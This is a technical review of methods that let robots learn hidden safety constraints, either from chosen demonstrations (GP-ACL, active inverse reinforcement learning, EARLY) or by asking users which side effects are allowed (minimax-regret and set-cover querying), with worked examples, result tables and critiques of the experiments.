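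Each contact gives a value, $g=0$, and a gradient direction, and a Gaussian process can fit both. In the car test, Chou and colleagues treated a state as forbidden only if its estimate was positive. The rate of wrongly allowed states was 1.7 per cent and the rate of wrongly forbidden states was 0.4 per cent. Adding a safety margin of two standard deviations cut the rate of wrongly allowed states to 0.07 per cent but raised the rate of wrongly forbidden states to 65 per cent. Well-chosen demonstrations reduce the variance, so the same margin rules out fewer states.

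### The loop

Ideally, the learner would request the demonstration with the greatest total variance at its points of contact. It can't find this demonstration directly because the contacts depend on the obstacle it is trying to learn, so GP-ACL uses guesses about the obstacle instead.

GP-ACL fits the Gaussian process to the contacts found so far and draws several random functions from the posterior, each describing a complete, plausible obstacle. Qiu and colleagues usually multiply the random part by 0.3, so the samples vary about a third as much as the posterior. On the boundary of each sampled obstacle, GP-ACL finds the point with the highest variance. It chooses a start and goal that should make the shortest path touch that point, requests the demonstration, adds the new contacts to its data and fits the process again. With the default settings, it makes two rounds of requests before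 the robot starts work, whereas other methods update their beliefs during execution.

To choose the start and goal, GP-ACL takes a small step from the chosen point into the sampled obstacle and draws a line perpendicular to that step. In three or more dimensions, where there are many such lines, it uses the one that stays inside the sampled obstacle longest. It then looks for the nearest safe point in each direction along the line, one for the start and one for the goal. If the obstacle bulges outwards at the chosen point, a straight path between them would cut through the bulge, so the expert has to go over it, touching it near the chosen point.

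This doesn't work where the boundary curves inward. One test obstacle is an hourglass about 14 units tall, 7.4 units wide at its widest and 2.6 at the waist. A vertical line just inside the waist exits the hourglass only near the top and bottom. The shortest path between those two exit points goes around both lobes and crosses the gap between them without touching the waist.

GP-ACL therefore also searches along the direction of the small step, which here runs straight across the waist. This puts the start in one dent and the goal in the opposite one, so the expert has to go around a lobe to reach the goal, and touches the lobe closer to the waist than on the first route. Because it is unknown whether the boundary bulges or is dented, GP-ACL requests both demonstrations. Even so, an expert that moves freely and minimises length never presses on the floor of a dent, because cutting across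 is always shorter, so the estimate there has to rely on the smoothness of the Gaussian process.

### Accuracy against random choice

Qiu and colleagues compare GP-ACL with a method that picks starts and goals at random. To score each learned constraint, they sample positions at random and count how many it correctly classifies as safe or forbidden. The unicycle is a simple wheeled vehicle, the quadcopter is a drone with a 12-dimensional state, and the point mass is an object whose acceleration the expert controls directly.

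| System | Obstacle | Accuracy, GP-ACL | Accuracy, random | Error, GP-ACL | Error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Rounded diamond | 0.9996 | 0.9788 | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle | Two ovals | 1.0 | 0.9912 | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle | Hourglass | 0.9956 | 0.9492 | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter | 3D hourglass | 0.9919 | 0.9423 | 0.81% | 5.77% |
| Point mass, 2D | Rounded diamond | 0.9952 | 0.9900 | 0.48% | 1.00% |
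| Point mass, 2D | Two ovals | 0.9960 | 0.9868 | 0.40% | 1.32% |
| Point mass, 2D | Hourglass | 0.9956 | 0.9652 | 0.44% | 3.48% |
| Point mass, 2D | Rectangle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 | 2.38% | 3.08% |
| Point mass, 3D | Three joined ellipsoids | 0.9914 | 0.9724 | 0.86% | 2.76% |

For the unicycle, GP-ACL misclassified 1, 0 and 11 out of 2,500 positions, while choosing the start and goal at random led to 53, 22 and 127 errors. The result of 0 errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.12 per cent. On the quadcopter, GP-ACL made about a seventh as many errors as random choice.

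The improvement is smallest for the rectangle, probably because a shortest path around a rectangle bends only at the corners and so gives no evidence about the flat sides. Sharp corners are also hard to fit with a Gaussian process that favours smooth functions. Chou and colleagues saw ripples in the estimate when they fitted a Gaussian process to box-shaped obstacles.

These are single figures with no spread over repeated runs, so a different set of random starts could change the comparison. They also depend on how much empty space the test area includes, since most errors are near the boundary, and they don't separate wrongly allowed states from wrongly forbidden ones.

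Qiu and colleagues also test a robot arm with seven joints, in simulation with an ellipsoidal obstacle in the space of joint angles, and on a real arm with a physical obstacle. They report that GP-ACL was more accurate than random choice in both, but show the errors only in pictures because, they say, a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample. Overall accuracy would be uninformative for the simulated arm, because the ellipsoid fills less than 4 per cent of the smallest box around it, so a learner that declared the whole box safe would be more than 96 per cent accurate. Separate rates for wrongly allowed and wrongly forbidden states would have been more useful.

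Random choice is also a weak baseline. The paper doesn't compare GP-ACL with demonstrations chosen by a person or by a simple rule, such as placing the start and goal on opposite sides of the current estimate. It doesn't test the two search directions separately either. The experiments support choosing demonstrations deliberately, but it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on this particular procedure.

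### Starts and goals that may be forbidden

GP-ACL has to place each start and goal in free space before it knows where free space is. It requires the place to be safe in the sampled obstacle, and also safe under the whole posterior with probability at least $\beta$. The paper writes the second condition as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(z)}{\sqrt{v(z)}}\right)\ge\beta ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. But $g$ is positive inside the obstacle, so the left side is the probability that the place is forbidden. The correct condition has a minus sign in front of $\mu(z)$. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, so this is probably a slip in the write-up, though the paper doesn't settle which version the experiments used. Its appendix makes a similar slip and defines the obstacle as the region where $g\le 0$. Taken literally, that would forbid everything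 outside the test shapes.

Even with the right sign, the condition is weak. Qiu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.55 for both ends of the first search and the goal of the second, and to 0.3 for the start of the second. At 0.55, the estimate need only be an eighth of a standard deviation on the safe side, and at 0.3 a place can pass even if it is more likely forbidden than safe. If the risks at the two ends were independent, both ends of a pair exactly at these limits would be safe about 30 per cent of the time in the first search and 17 per cent in the second. The implementation often treats the conditions as penalties, so a chosen place may not meet even these limits.

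A forbidden start does no harm in simulation, because the solver finds no path from it. With a physical robot, someone has to move the robot to the start, which could cause a collision. An expert who checks the request first can refuse it. A refusal would show that the start, the goal or both are forbidden, but GP-ACL can't use this information because it learns only from contacts. A stricter $\beta$ would lower the risk, but it would leave few starts and goals to choose from early on, when most of the space is uncertain.

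### When the expert is not a solver

In GP-ACL's loop, a numerical solver computes the demonstrations, and the paper describes no human teacher. The solver's paths satisfy the KKT conditions almost exactly, unlike a person's. Suppose a person with an unsteady hand passes through (1,0.1) while moving from (0,0) to (2,0), with nothing blocking the path. The formula gives a push of (0,−0.4), so the learner infers an obstacle that isn't there. A tolerance would remove small false contacts but also hide gentle real ones.

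A learner that assumes the wrong objective makes similar errors. If a person likes to stay a hand's width from the edge of a table, they turn before reaching it, and a learner that assumes they want the shortest path will put the boundary too far out. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) presents a method that can infer both the objective and the constraint. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (2025) allows for random disturbances but assumes that the expert plans optimally for the worst of them and that the learner knows the general form of the constraint.

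Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on GP-ACL, drop the assumption of known dynamics. They also object that Gaussian processes scale poorly with the amount of data. The standard calculation inverts a matrix, which takes about eight times as long when the number of observations doubles. In the seven-joint arm's space, each contact adds eight observations, one for the value of $g$ and seven for its gradient.

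### Changing the environment instead

Another way to get an informative demonstration is to change the effects of the expert's actions. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses from a fixed set of environments that share a reward but differ in their dynamics. For example, a robotics lab could change the friction or weight of an object. The aim is to learn a reward that also predicts good behaviour in other environments.

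Their algorithm first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment $P$, it then computes a matrix $H_P$ that measures how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the reward changed. With $H_k$ as the sum of these matrices over the first $k$ rounds, the information still to gain is

$$g_k(P)=\big\|H_k^{\dagger/2}\,H_P\,H_k^{\dagger/2}\big\|_2 ,$$

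where $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse. This is large when behaviour in $P$ depends on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain, and the algorithm requests the next demonstration where it is largest. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. GP-ACL has no comparable guarantee.

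In a test with 100 random 49-cell mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100, although the proof doesn't cover that version. When all the environments gave the same information, choosing among them brought no benefit. The algorithm often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, the expert wanders evenly, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can reach.

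A similar request on the nine-cell grid would block (2,2) and ask the expert to walk from (1,1) to (3,1) again, so that the only route is through row 3. The start and goal are already known to be safe. If the expert takes the route, one demonstration proves all three doubtful cells safe. If the expert refuses, at least one of the three is forbidden, which leaves seven of the eight candidates. But with a flat prior, the expert refuses seven times out of eight.

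Villin and colleagues don't test anything like this. They learn rewards, and their theory doesn't apply to hard constraints because it assumes bounded rewards and an expert that takes every action with nonzero probability. They also experiment only in small, finite environments.

### Requests that people can answer

In *Give Me an Example Like This*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) tested requests for whole demonstrations with human participants. Their algorithm, EARLY, learns navigation tasks with a known reward. After each practice run, it compares the value it predicted at each step with the reward it received plus the value it predicted for the next step, then averages the gaps. If the average is among the largest in the last 20 runs, EARLY requests a demonstration from the starting point of the run with the largest average.

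Eighteen people used a joystick to guide an agent to a fixed goal. With EARLY, the agent needed 42 per cent fewer practice steps than when people chose the starts themselves, and 22 per cent fewer than with a method that requests help for isolated steps. EARLY also took less than half as much of people's time as choosing the starts themselves, and they reported less mental effort. When choosing, half of them spread the starts evenly, and evenly spread starts would be a sensible baseline for GP-ACL too.

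A follow-up was less favourable to EARLY. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an algorithm that starts with easy requests near the goal and gradually makes them harder. Twenty-six people, half with each algorithm, taught a simulated robot arm to push a cube past an obstacle. EARLY took about two and a half times as long, though this includes the robot's training between requests. To get ten successful demonstrations, people had a median of 11 failed attempts with EARLY and 5 with the other algorithm. Only one of the 13 people using EARLY realised that it requested demonstrations where it was uncertain. *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (2023) instead guides novices in choosing a good set of demonstrations themselves.

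Neither experiment with EARLY involved a hidden constraint, but GP-ACL would probably be harder for people to use. It also chooses requests by uncertainty, and it is designed to request paths that start close to an obstacle and brush against it. In the cube task, an attempt failed if the cube touched the obstacle. With a real robot, such contact would be a violation, and the request would have caused it even though the teacher knew where the obstacle was.

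## Asking which side effects are allowed

A robot can also ask for permission in words, and if it waits for the answer before it moves, asking can't cause a violation. To spare the user's time, it should ask only questions whose answers could change what it does.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) is about a robot that already has a safe plan and may ask one question to find a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, is about a robot that has no safe plan and keeps asking questions until it finds one or proves that none exists.

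### Free, locked and unknown features

Both papers use an office as their example. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and gets it dirty. The robot could instead go through door 1, which is open, then push box 1 or box 2 aside and open door 2. In the 2018 version, it could also walk around all the boxes to door 2, which takes longest. The user knows whether the boxes contain anything fragile, but the robot doesn't.

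A state in this office is a list of features, such as the robot's position, the position of each box, and whether the carpet is clean. For the user, each feature is either free, meaning the robot may change it, or locked, meaning the robot may not. The robot knows whether some features are free or locked. The rest are unknown, and it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. This is a conservative policy under a hard constraint, and it leaves no wrongly allowed states as long as the robot is right about the features it counts as free.

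The robot plans with a linear programme much like the one in PCSE. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The programme is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{a'}x(s',a')=\mathbf{1}[s'=s_0]+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\;\text{ for all } s',$$

with the further condition that $x(s,a)=0$ in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. The equation makes the visits consistent with the starting state $s_0$ and the way the world works. The further condition is strict. The robot may not move an unknown box and put it back, because the box is out of place in between.

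### Features that can't change the plan

The office also has a box 3 and a door 3, and the robot doesn't know whether it may move the box or open the door. It has no reason to ask, because the best plan does neither, whatever the user says about the other features.

To find such features, the 2018 paper defines a dominating policy as the best plan for some possible division of the unknown features into free and locked ones. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. The office has four dominating policies:

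| Plan, from best to worst | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | carpet |
| Push box 1 aside | box 1, door 2 |
| Push box 2 aside | box 2, door 2 |
| Walk around the boxes | door 2 |

With six unknown features, a robot could solve 64 planning problems, one for each set of locked features. The algorithm DomPolicies needs only five. It begins with nothing locked and gets the carpet plan. That plan remains the best whenever the carpet is unlocked, so the algorithm can skip every other such set. Then it locks the carpet and gets the plan with box 1, which is also the answer when the carpet and box 2 are locked. Locking the carpet and box 1 gives the plan with box 2. Locking the carpet and door 2 leaves no plan, and adding more locks can't create one. Locking the carpet and boxes 1 and 2 leaves the walk around them. None of these plans touches box 3 or door 3, so the algorithm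 never has to lock either.

The four relevant features form 16 possible sets, and the shortcuts remove 11 of them. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature still doubles the work. Irrelevant features add almost no work, which helps in a building with many objects far from the robot's route.

On the nine-cell grid, (3,3) is irrelevant in this sense to the walk to (1,3), but a learner that picks queries where its candidate constraints disagree might still ask about it.

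### One question about several features

Suppose the user has said that the robot may open door 2 but must not dirty the carpet. Walking around the boxes is now safe, but it is the slowest of the four plans. The robot may ask the user one more question, about at most $k$ features, and the user will say whether each one is free.

Let $\Phi_q$ be the features in the question and $\Phi_c$ the unknown features that are in fact free. After the answer, the robot may change the features that are in both sets. Write $u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c)$ for the value of its best safe plan at that point. The maximum regret of a question is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of some other question:

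$$MR(\Phi_q)=\max_{\Phi_{q'},\,\Phi_c}\big[u(\Phi_{q'},\Phi_c)-u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c)\big].$$

The robot asks the question whose maximum regret is smallest, which is called the minimax-regret query.

An example modelled on one in their conference slides shows how this differs from asking about the best plan. There are three carpets, and the robot may ask about two. Crossing carpets 1 and 2 adds no time, crossing only carpet 1 adds one minute, crossing only carpet 3 adds ten, and avoiding all the carpets adds twenty.

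| Question | Worst case | Delay after this question | Delay after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpets 1 and 2 | 1 locked, 3 free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Carpets 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carpets 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 free, 3 locked | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The fastest route uses carpets 1 and 2, so a greedy robot would ask about those. If the user then refuses carpet 1, the robot is left with the twenty-minute route. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 instead gives it a second chance to avoid that route and adds at most a minute.

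The minimax-regret criterion comes from work on unknown rewards, including Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). It needs no probabilities and limits the loss in every case, but it gives unlikely cases as much weight as likely ones. If carpets 1 and 2 were each free with probability 0.99 and carpet 3 with probability 0.5, the greedy query, which asks about carpets 1 and 2, would lead to an expected delay of 0.21 minutes, against 1.14 for the minimax-regret query, so a robot that knew these probabilities should ask the greedy one.

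### Finding the question without trying them all

With ten relevant features and $k=4$, there are 210 possible questions. Applying the definition directly requires comparing each question with all 210 in each of 1,024 possible cases, which takes about 45 million comparisons.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh first simplify the regret. The worst case for a question is always one in which some rival plan is safe and nothing else is free, since any other free feature could only help the robot. So it is enough to go through the dominating policies that change at most $k$ unknown features:

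$$MR(\Phi_q)=\max_{\pi'}\Big[V^{\pi'}-V^{*}\big(\Phi_q\cap\Phi_{\text{rel}}(\pi')\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Phi_{\text{rel}}(\pi')$ is the set of unknown features that plan $\pi'$ changes, $V^{\pi'}$ is the plan's value, and $V^{*}(F)$ is the value of the best plan that changes no unknown features outside $F$. For the question about carpets 1 and 2, the worst rival is the route over carpet 3. That route crosses neither carpet in the question, so the robot must take the slowest route, and the formula gives $-10-(-20)=10$.

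Their algorithm, MMRQ-k, also skips questions that it can rule out in advance. If it finds that a question does worst against a certain plan, then any other question that asks about the same features of that plan, or only some of them, must have at least as much regret. The algorithm also builds up the set of features it considers gradually. It starts with the features in one question, adds those of the plan that the question does worst against, and forms new questions from the enlarged set. It can stop when no question adds a new feature, even if it hasn't looked at every feature, because the best question so far is then the best overall.

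How much this saves depends on the layout. If $n$ carpets offer alternative routes, ranked from best to worst, and $k=2$, the algorithm considers only the first three carpets and returns the first two. In another of the paper's layouts, it would have to evaluate every pair.

### Ten carpets

To test MMRQ-k, Zhang, Durfee and Singh ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets placed at random. The robot could move north, east or northeast. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, and every other cell had a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot usually preferred carpets. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed a safe route.

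MMRQ-k always found a minimax-regret query and took much less time than evaluating every question. A greedy method called Chain of Adversaries was faster still. It builds the question by repeatedly adding the features of a plan that would cause high regret. It did nearly as well as MMRQ-k for small $k$ and worse as $k$ grew, but once $k$ approached ten, nearly any question included the relevant carpets. The gap between the two methods was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

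The score in these tests was maximum regret, scaled so that the best question gets 0 and a useless one gets 1. MMRQ-k is designed to minimise maximum regret, so its perfect score confirms the proof and the code but doesn't show that maximum regret is a good criterion. A further test using expected regret is more informative. When each carpet had the same probability of being free, MMRQ-k beat the greedy method except where that probability was close to 0 or 1. The paper reports this result in one sentence, without figures.

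Larger problems require shortcuts, such as computing only some of the dominating policies. The robot may then ask a worse question, but its plan remains safe because it still changes only what the user has explicitly allowed. The paper also sketches richer permissions, such as letting the robot open door 2 if it closes the door afterwards. In this example, MMRQ-k asks about door 2 and the carpet, while the greedy method asks two things about door 2. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so an answer about the carpet is more useful than a second answer about the door.

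### When no safe plan is known

In the 2020 version of the office, every route to the switch changes an unknown feature. The robot could stay where it is and harm nothing, but then the switch stays on. The planning programme therefore also requires the robot to reach the goal at least a given discounted number of times. A safe plan must now meet this requirement and leave locked and unknown features unchanged.

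The robot asks about one feature at a time and can use each answer to choose the next question. It stops when it knows enough free features to carry out a plan, or enough locked ones to be sure that no plan will work. To minimise the expected number of questions, the robot needs to estimate how likely each feature is to be free. Bad estimates lead to unnecessary questions but don't make the robot unsafe, because it still acts only on explicit permissions.

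Proving that there is no safe plan means blocking every plan. The robot lists the unknown features that each dominating policy changes:

$$\{\text{carpet}\},\quad\{\text{door 2, box 1}\},\quad\{\text{door 2, box 2}\}.$$

If every set on this list contains a feature known to be locked, no safe plan exists. Knowing that the carpet and door 2 are locked would be enough to show this. Finding such features is a set-cover problem, in which one picks items so that every set on a list contains at least one of them.

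Proving that there is a safe plan turns out to have the same form. Zhang, Durfee and Singh borrow a concept from linear programming, the irreducible infeasible set. In the robot's problem, this is a set of features that blocks every plan when all of them are locked and everything else is free, but stops blocking as soon as any one of them is freed. The office has two:

$$\{\text{carpet, door 2}\},\quad\{\text{carpet, box 1, box 2}\}.$$

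If each of these contains a feature known to be free, nothing can block every plan, so at least one plan is safe. Knowing that the carpet is free would be enough, as would knowing that door 2 and either box are free.

Each answer shortens one of the lists. If door 2 is free, the robot crosses off the blocking set $\{\text{carpet, door 2}\}$ and deletes door 2 from the plans that use it. If door 2 is locked, the robot crosses off both plans that use it and deletes it from the blocking sets. Once either list is empty, the robot knows whether a safe plan exists and can stop asking.

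The paper also gives a shortcut for computing the blocking sets, as those that share exactly one feature with every plan. Unlike the definition, the shortcut misses some blocking sets. If three plans change $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$, then locking $a$ and $b$ blocks all three, but $\{a,b\}$ shares two features with the first plan. The shortcut finds no blocking sets here, and the robot would take the empty list to mean that a safe plan exists, before asking anything. The planning programme would then fail to produce one, so the error needn't cause a violation.

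### Three features

Suppose the user has ruled out the carpet. This leaves door 2, which every plan needs, and two boxes, one of which the robot has to move. In the paper's example with this structure, the door is free with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.6.

The best strategy is to ask about the door first. A robot that pursues the plan most likely to be safe would start with a box instead. Both plans have a probability of $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ of being safe, so the robot picks one, say the plan with box 1, and asks about the box first because it is more likely to be free than the door.

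| Strategy | Answers | Probability | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door first | Door locked | 0.50 | 1 |
| | Door free, box 1 free | 0.30 | 2 |
| | Door free, box 1 locked, then ask about box 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Likeliest plan first | Box 1 free, then ask about the door | 0.60 | 2 |
| | Box 1 locked, box 2 locked | 0.16 | 2 |
| | Box 1 locked, box 2 free, then ask about the door | 0.24 | 3 |

The expected number of questions is

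$$0.5\times1+0.3\times2+0.2\times3=1.7$$

when the robot starts with the door, and

$$0.6\times2+0.16\times2+0.24\times3=2.24$$

when it pursues the likeliest plan. The difference comes from the chance of stopping after one question. If the door is locked, the robot can give up at once, whereas no single answer about a box settles anything. Pursuing the likeliest plan ignores the possibility of failure, although in this example there is no safe plan 58 per cent of the time.

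### Two heuristics

Finding the best strategy exactly requires planning for $3^n$ situations, because each of the $n$ relevant features can be free, locked or still unknown. Zhang, Durfee and Singh propose two rules that need less computation and choose one question at a time.

The set-cover heuristic measures the expected progress on both lists. Let $p(\phi)$ be the probability that feature $\phi$ is free, let $B$ be the number of blocking sets that remain and $B(\phi)$ the number that contain $\phi$, and let $D$ and $D(\phi)$ be the same counts for the plans. The robot asks about the feature with the highest

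$$h(\phi)=p(\phi)\,\frac{B(\phi)}{B}+\big(1-p(\phi)\big)\,\frac{D(\phi)}{D}.$$

In the example, the blocking sets are $\{\text{door}\}$ and $\{\text{box 1, box 2}\}$. The door scores $0.5\times\tfrac12+0.5\times\tfrac22=0.75$, and each box scores $0.6\times\tfrac12+0.4\times\tfrac12=0.5$. The robot therefore correctly asks about the door.

This rule can lead the robot to ask more questions than necessary because it doesn't account for which list the robot is likely to finish. Suppose the door is free with probability 0.9 and each box with probability 0.1. The door scores 0.55 and each box 0.5, so the robot again begins with the door. But the boxes are probably both locked, in which case the answer about the door doesn't help. Starting with the door takes 2.71 questions on average, compared with 2.09 when starting with a box.

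The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer. If a safe plan exists, the robot has to cover all the blocking sets, and one question covers at most $\max_\phi p(\phi)B(\phi)$ of them in expectation. Dividing the number of sets by this maximum gives a rough count of the questions needed. The heuristic does the same for the plans and weights each count by the probability of that outcome:

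$$ICR=\frac{P(\text{safe plan})\,B}{\max_\phi p(\phi)B(\phi)}+\frac{P(\text{no safe plan})\,D}{\max_\phi\,(1-p(\phi))D(\phi)}.$$

The robot asks about the feature with the lowest expected $ICR$ after the answer. With the unlikely boxes, this value is 3.33 for the door and 1.21 for a box, so the robot correctly starts with a box. The true numbers of remaining questions are 1.71 and 1.09. The estimate for the door is almost double the true number, but the heuristic only has to rank the questions correctly.

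### What the theory guarantees

The argument for asking greedily is that progress on each list is adaptive submodular, which means the expected gain from a question never grows as the robot learns more. If asking about box 1 is expected to cover half a set now, it won't be expected to cover more later. For problems like this, a greedy rule can't do much worse than the best strategy.

*Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) recounts how researchers have revised the bound on how much worse the greedy rule can be than the optimum. Golovin and Krause introduced the framework in 2011 and claimed that the greedy rule is within a factor of $1+\ln Q$ of the optimum, where $Q$ is the value of full coverage. Other researchers found a flaw in the proof, and a revised version claimed a factor of $(1+\ln Q)^2$. Harris and Nagarajan refute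 the revised claim with an example in which $Q=1$, so greedy should have been optimal, but its ratio to the optimum is 1.15. A computer search found examples with a ratio of 1.3. The best general bound they cite is $4(1+\ln Q)$, but the original $1+\ln Q$ is correct when the items are independent.

The robot's problem assumes independence, but these bounds also require that full coverage is always possible, and the robot doesn't know in advance which of its lists it can cover. Telling it that a safe plan exists wouldn't restore the guarantee. The robot would then know that at least one of the two boxes was free, so hearing that box 1 is locked would raise the probability that box 2 is free from 0.71 to 1. This would increase the gain from asking about box 2, which adaptive submodularity rules out. Zhang, Durfee and Singh prove no bound for either heuristic and leave one to future work.

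An older result comes close to filling this gap. Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover*, study how to find out whether a logical formula is true when it costs something to check each variable. "Is there a safe plan?" is such a formula. They combine the two lists in a single measure of progress,

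$$g=BD-(B-b)(D-d),$$

where $B$ and $D$ are the initial numbers of blocking sets and plans, and $b$ and $d$ are the numbers covered so far. This reaches its maximum, $BD$, as soon as either list is finished, and one of them always will be. Asking greedily by this measure therefore takes at most $1+\ln(BD)$ times the best expected number of questions. Their proof relied on Golovin and Krause's bound, but the later result for independent items supports it.

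With three features the factor is $1+\ln4$, or about 2.4. In the case with the unlikely boxes, the rule makes the same mistake as the set-cover heuristic by beginning with the door. It takes 2.71 questions instead of 2.09, a ratio of 1.3, but the factor limits how many extra questions such mistakes can add.

### Ten to fourteen carpets

The 2020 experiments use a 6-by-6 grid with five random walls and between 10 and 14 carpets. The robot starts in one corner, the switch is in the opposite one, and each carpet has its own random probability of being free. There are 200 trials for each number of carpets.

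Both heuristics asked nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy and fewer than the simpler rules, such as pursuing the most likely plan. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic was slightly closer to the optimum and slightly slower to compute. With 14 carpets, finding the optimal question took 41 seconds on average. If every carpet is relevant, going from 10 to 14 carpets multiplies the number of situations by 81, from about 59,000 to 4.8 million.

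All the strategies needed roughly 1.5 to 3 questions on average, so a better rule saves perhaps one question per task. Computing the optimum improves on this only slightly, which isn't worth a 41-second wait. Saving questions matters more in a large building or for a robot that gets many tasks a day.

A second set of trials fixed the number of carpets at 14 and varied how likely they were to be free. A rule that uses only the blocking sets did well when most carpets were probably free, and a rule that uses only the plans did well when most were probably locked. The two heuristics did well across the whole range. Another rule, which chooses the feature to ask about whose answer would make one of the outcomes most probable, had done almost as well in the first trials but did much worse in some parts of this range.

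The researchers also tried a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, where listing all the plans takes too long. The robot spent five seconds listing what it could and chose its question from the incomplete lists. An incomplete list can become empty too early, so the robot used the planning programme to decide when to stop. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest to the baseline, an oracle that already knew all the answers and asked only enough questions to prove the outcome.

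### Features that depend on each other

Both papers assume that an answer about one feature says nothing about the others. In an office, a user who won't let the robot move one box may well object to moving the others too. If the two boxes in the three-feature example always had the same status, the robot would never need to ask about both, and the expected number of questions would fall from 1.7 to 1.5. In this case the assumption only wastes questions, but it is more dangerous when one permission depends on another. For example, the robot may be allowed to leave an inside door open only while the outside door is shut. If the user just says "yes" about the inside door, the robot could leave both doors open and let the cat out.

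*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) drops the assumption of independence. The robot groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where the user's answers have differed most from its predictions. It then trains a classifier to predict how bad an action would be in states it hasn't asked about. It can also choose whether to ask the user to approve an action, correct one, demonstrate a safe one or pick the safer of two, based on how much it expects to learn and how much effort each takes.

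This approach gives up the guarantee that comes from treating unknown features as locked, because the robot starts from the opposite assumption, that none of its actions has bad side effects. What it learns becomes a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Some of the questions are also risky, because a robot that asks for corrections acts first and relies on the user to step in.

### Words and models

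The 2020 paper assumes that somebody has given the robot a list of features that the user understands. If the list has no entry for the cat, the robot can't ask about it. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that can learn a missing concept. In its test, which uses a simplified version of Minecraft, the user wants the agent to stay out of a storage area, but the agent sees only images and has no concept of a storage area.

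PRESCA shows the user a series of states and asks whether each is in the storage area. Random states would mostly be outside it, so the system looks for likely examples. The user might say, for instance, that the agent has to be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. If the system can already recognise the ladder, it looks at the states just before the agent picked it up. The system then trains a classifier on the user's labels, and later users can rely on that classifier too. This relaxes the assumption that the user and the system share a vocabulary, but if the classifier mislabels a state, the system may wrongly allow it. The method also helps only if the user thinks of the concept.

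Zhang, Durfee and Singh also assume that the robot knows exactly what its actions do. If its model doesn't include the vase that its arm will hit on the way to door 2, the plan looks safe and the robot doesn't ask about it. Anand and Saisubramanian allow for such gaps, since their user judges actions directly and can object to effects that the robot's model leaves out.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) deals with a different mismatch, in which the user is wrong about what the robot can do. A user who thinks that a robot can't jump onto the table won't mention that it shouldn't. The algorithm works out what the user would expect the robot to do, given the reward the user specified. Any state that no optimal plan would visit under the user's model of the world might be forbidden. If the robot's actual plan needs such a state, the robot asks the user about it. On grids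 of up to 144 cells, it asked between about 1 and 14 questions on average and took less than four minutes. But the algorithm assumes that both the robot's model of the world and the user's are known.

They also ran the 2018 method, with $k=2$ and every feature unknown, and it solved none of their problems within 30 minutes. Its running time can double with each relevant feature, so its failure on the large grids is expected. Its failure on the smallest grid, a maze of nine cells, is harder to explain, because there were only 512 sets to consider if each cell was one feature. The implementation may have been slow, but the result suggests that the method suits problems with a few relevant objects better than problems in which every cell is uncertain.

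### Answers that may be wrong

All of these methods for learning about side effects assume that the user answers correctly, and Anand and Saisubramanian say so explicitly. Elsewhere, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests robots with a simulated person who names the true cause of a failure 80 per cent of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15 per cent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time. But those robots ask why something went wrong, so a wrong answer leads to a useless repair, whereas a wrong answer about a locked feature leads to a violation.

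Suppose the user answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, and has told the robot that door 2 and box 1 are free. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that at least one is locked. The robot could ask again before it does something serious, but that helps only if the user doesn't repeat the mistake.

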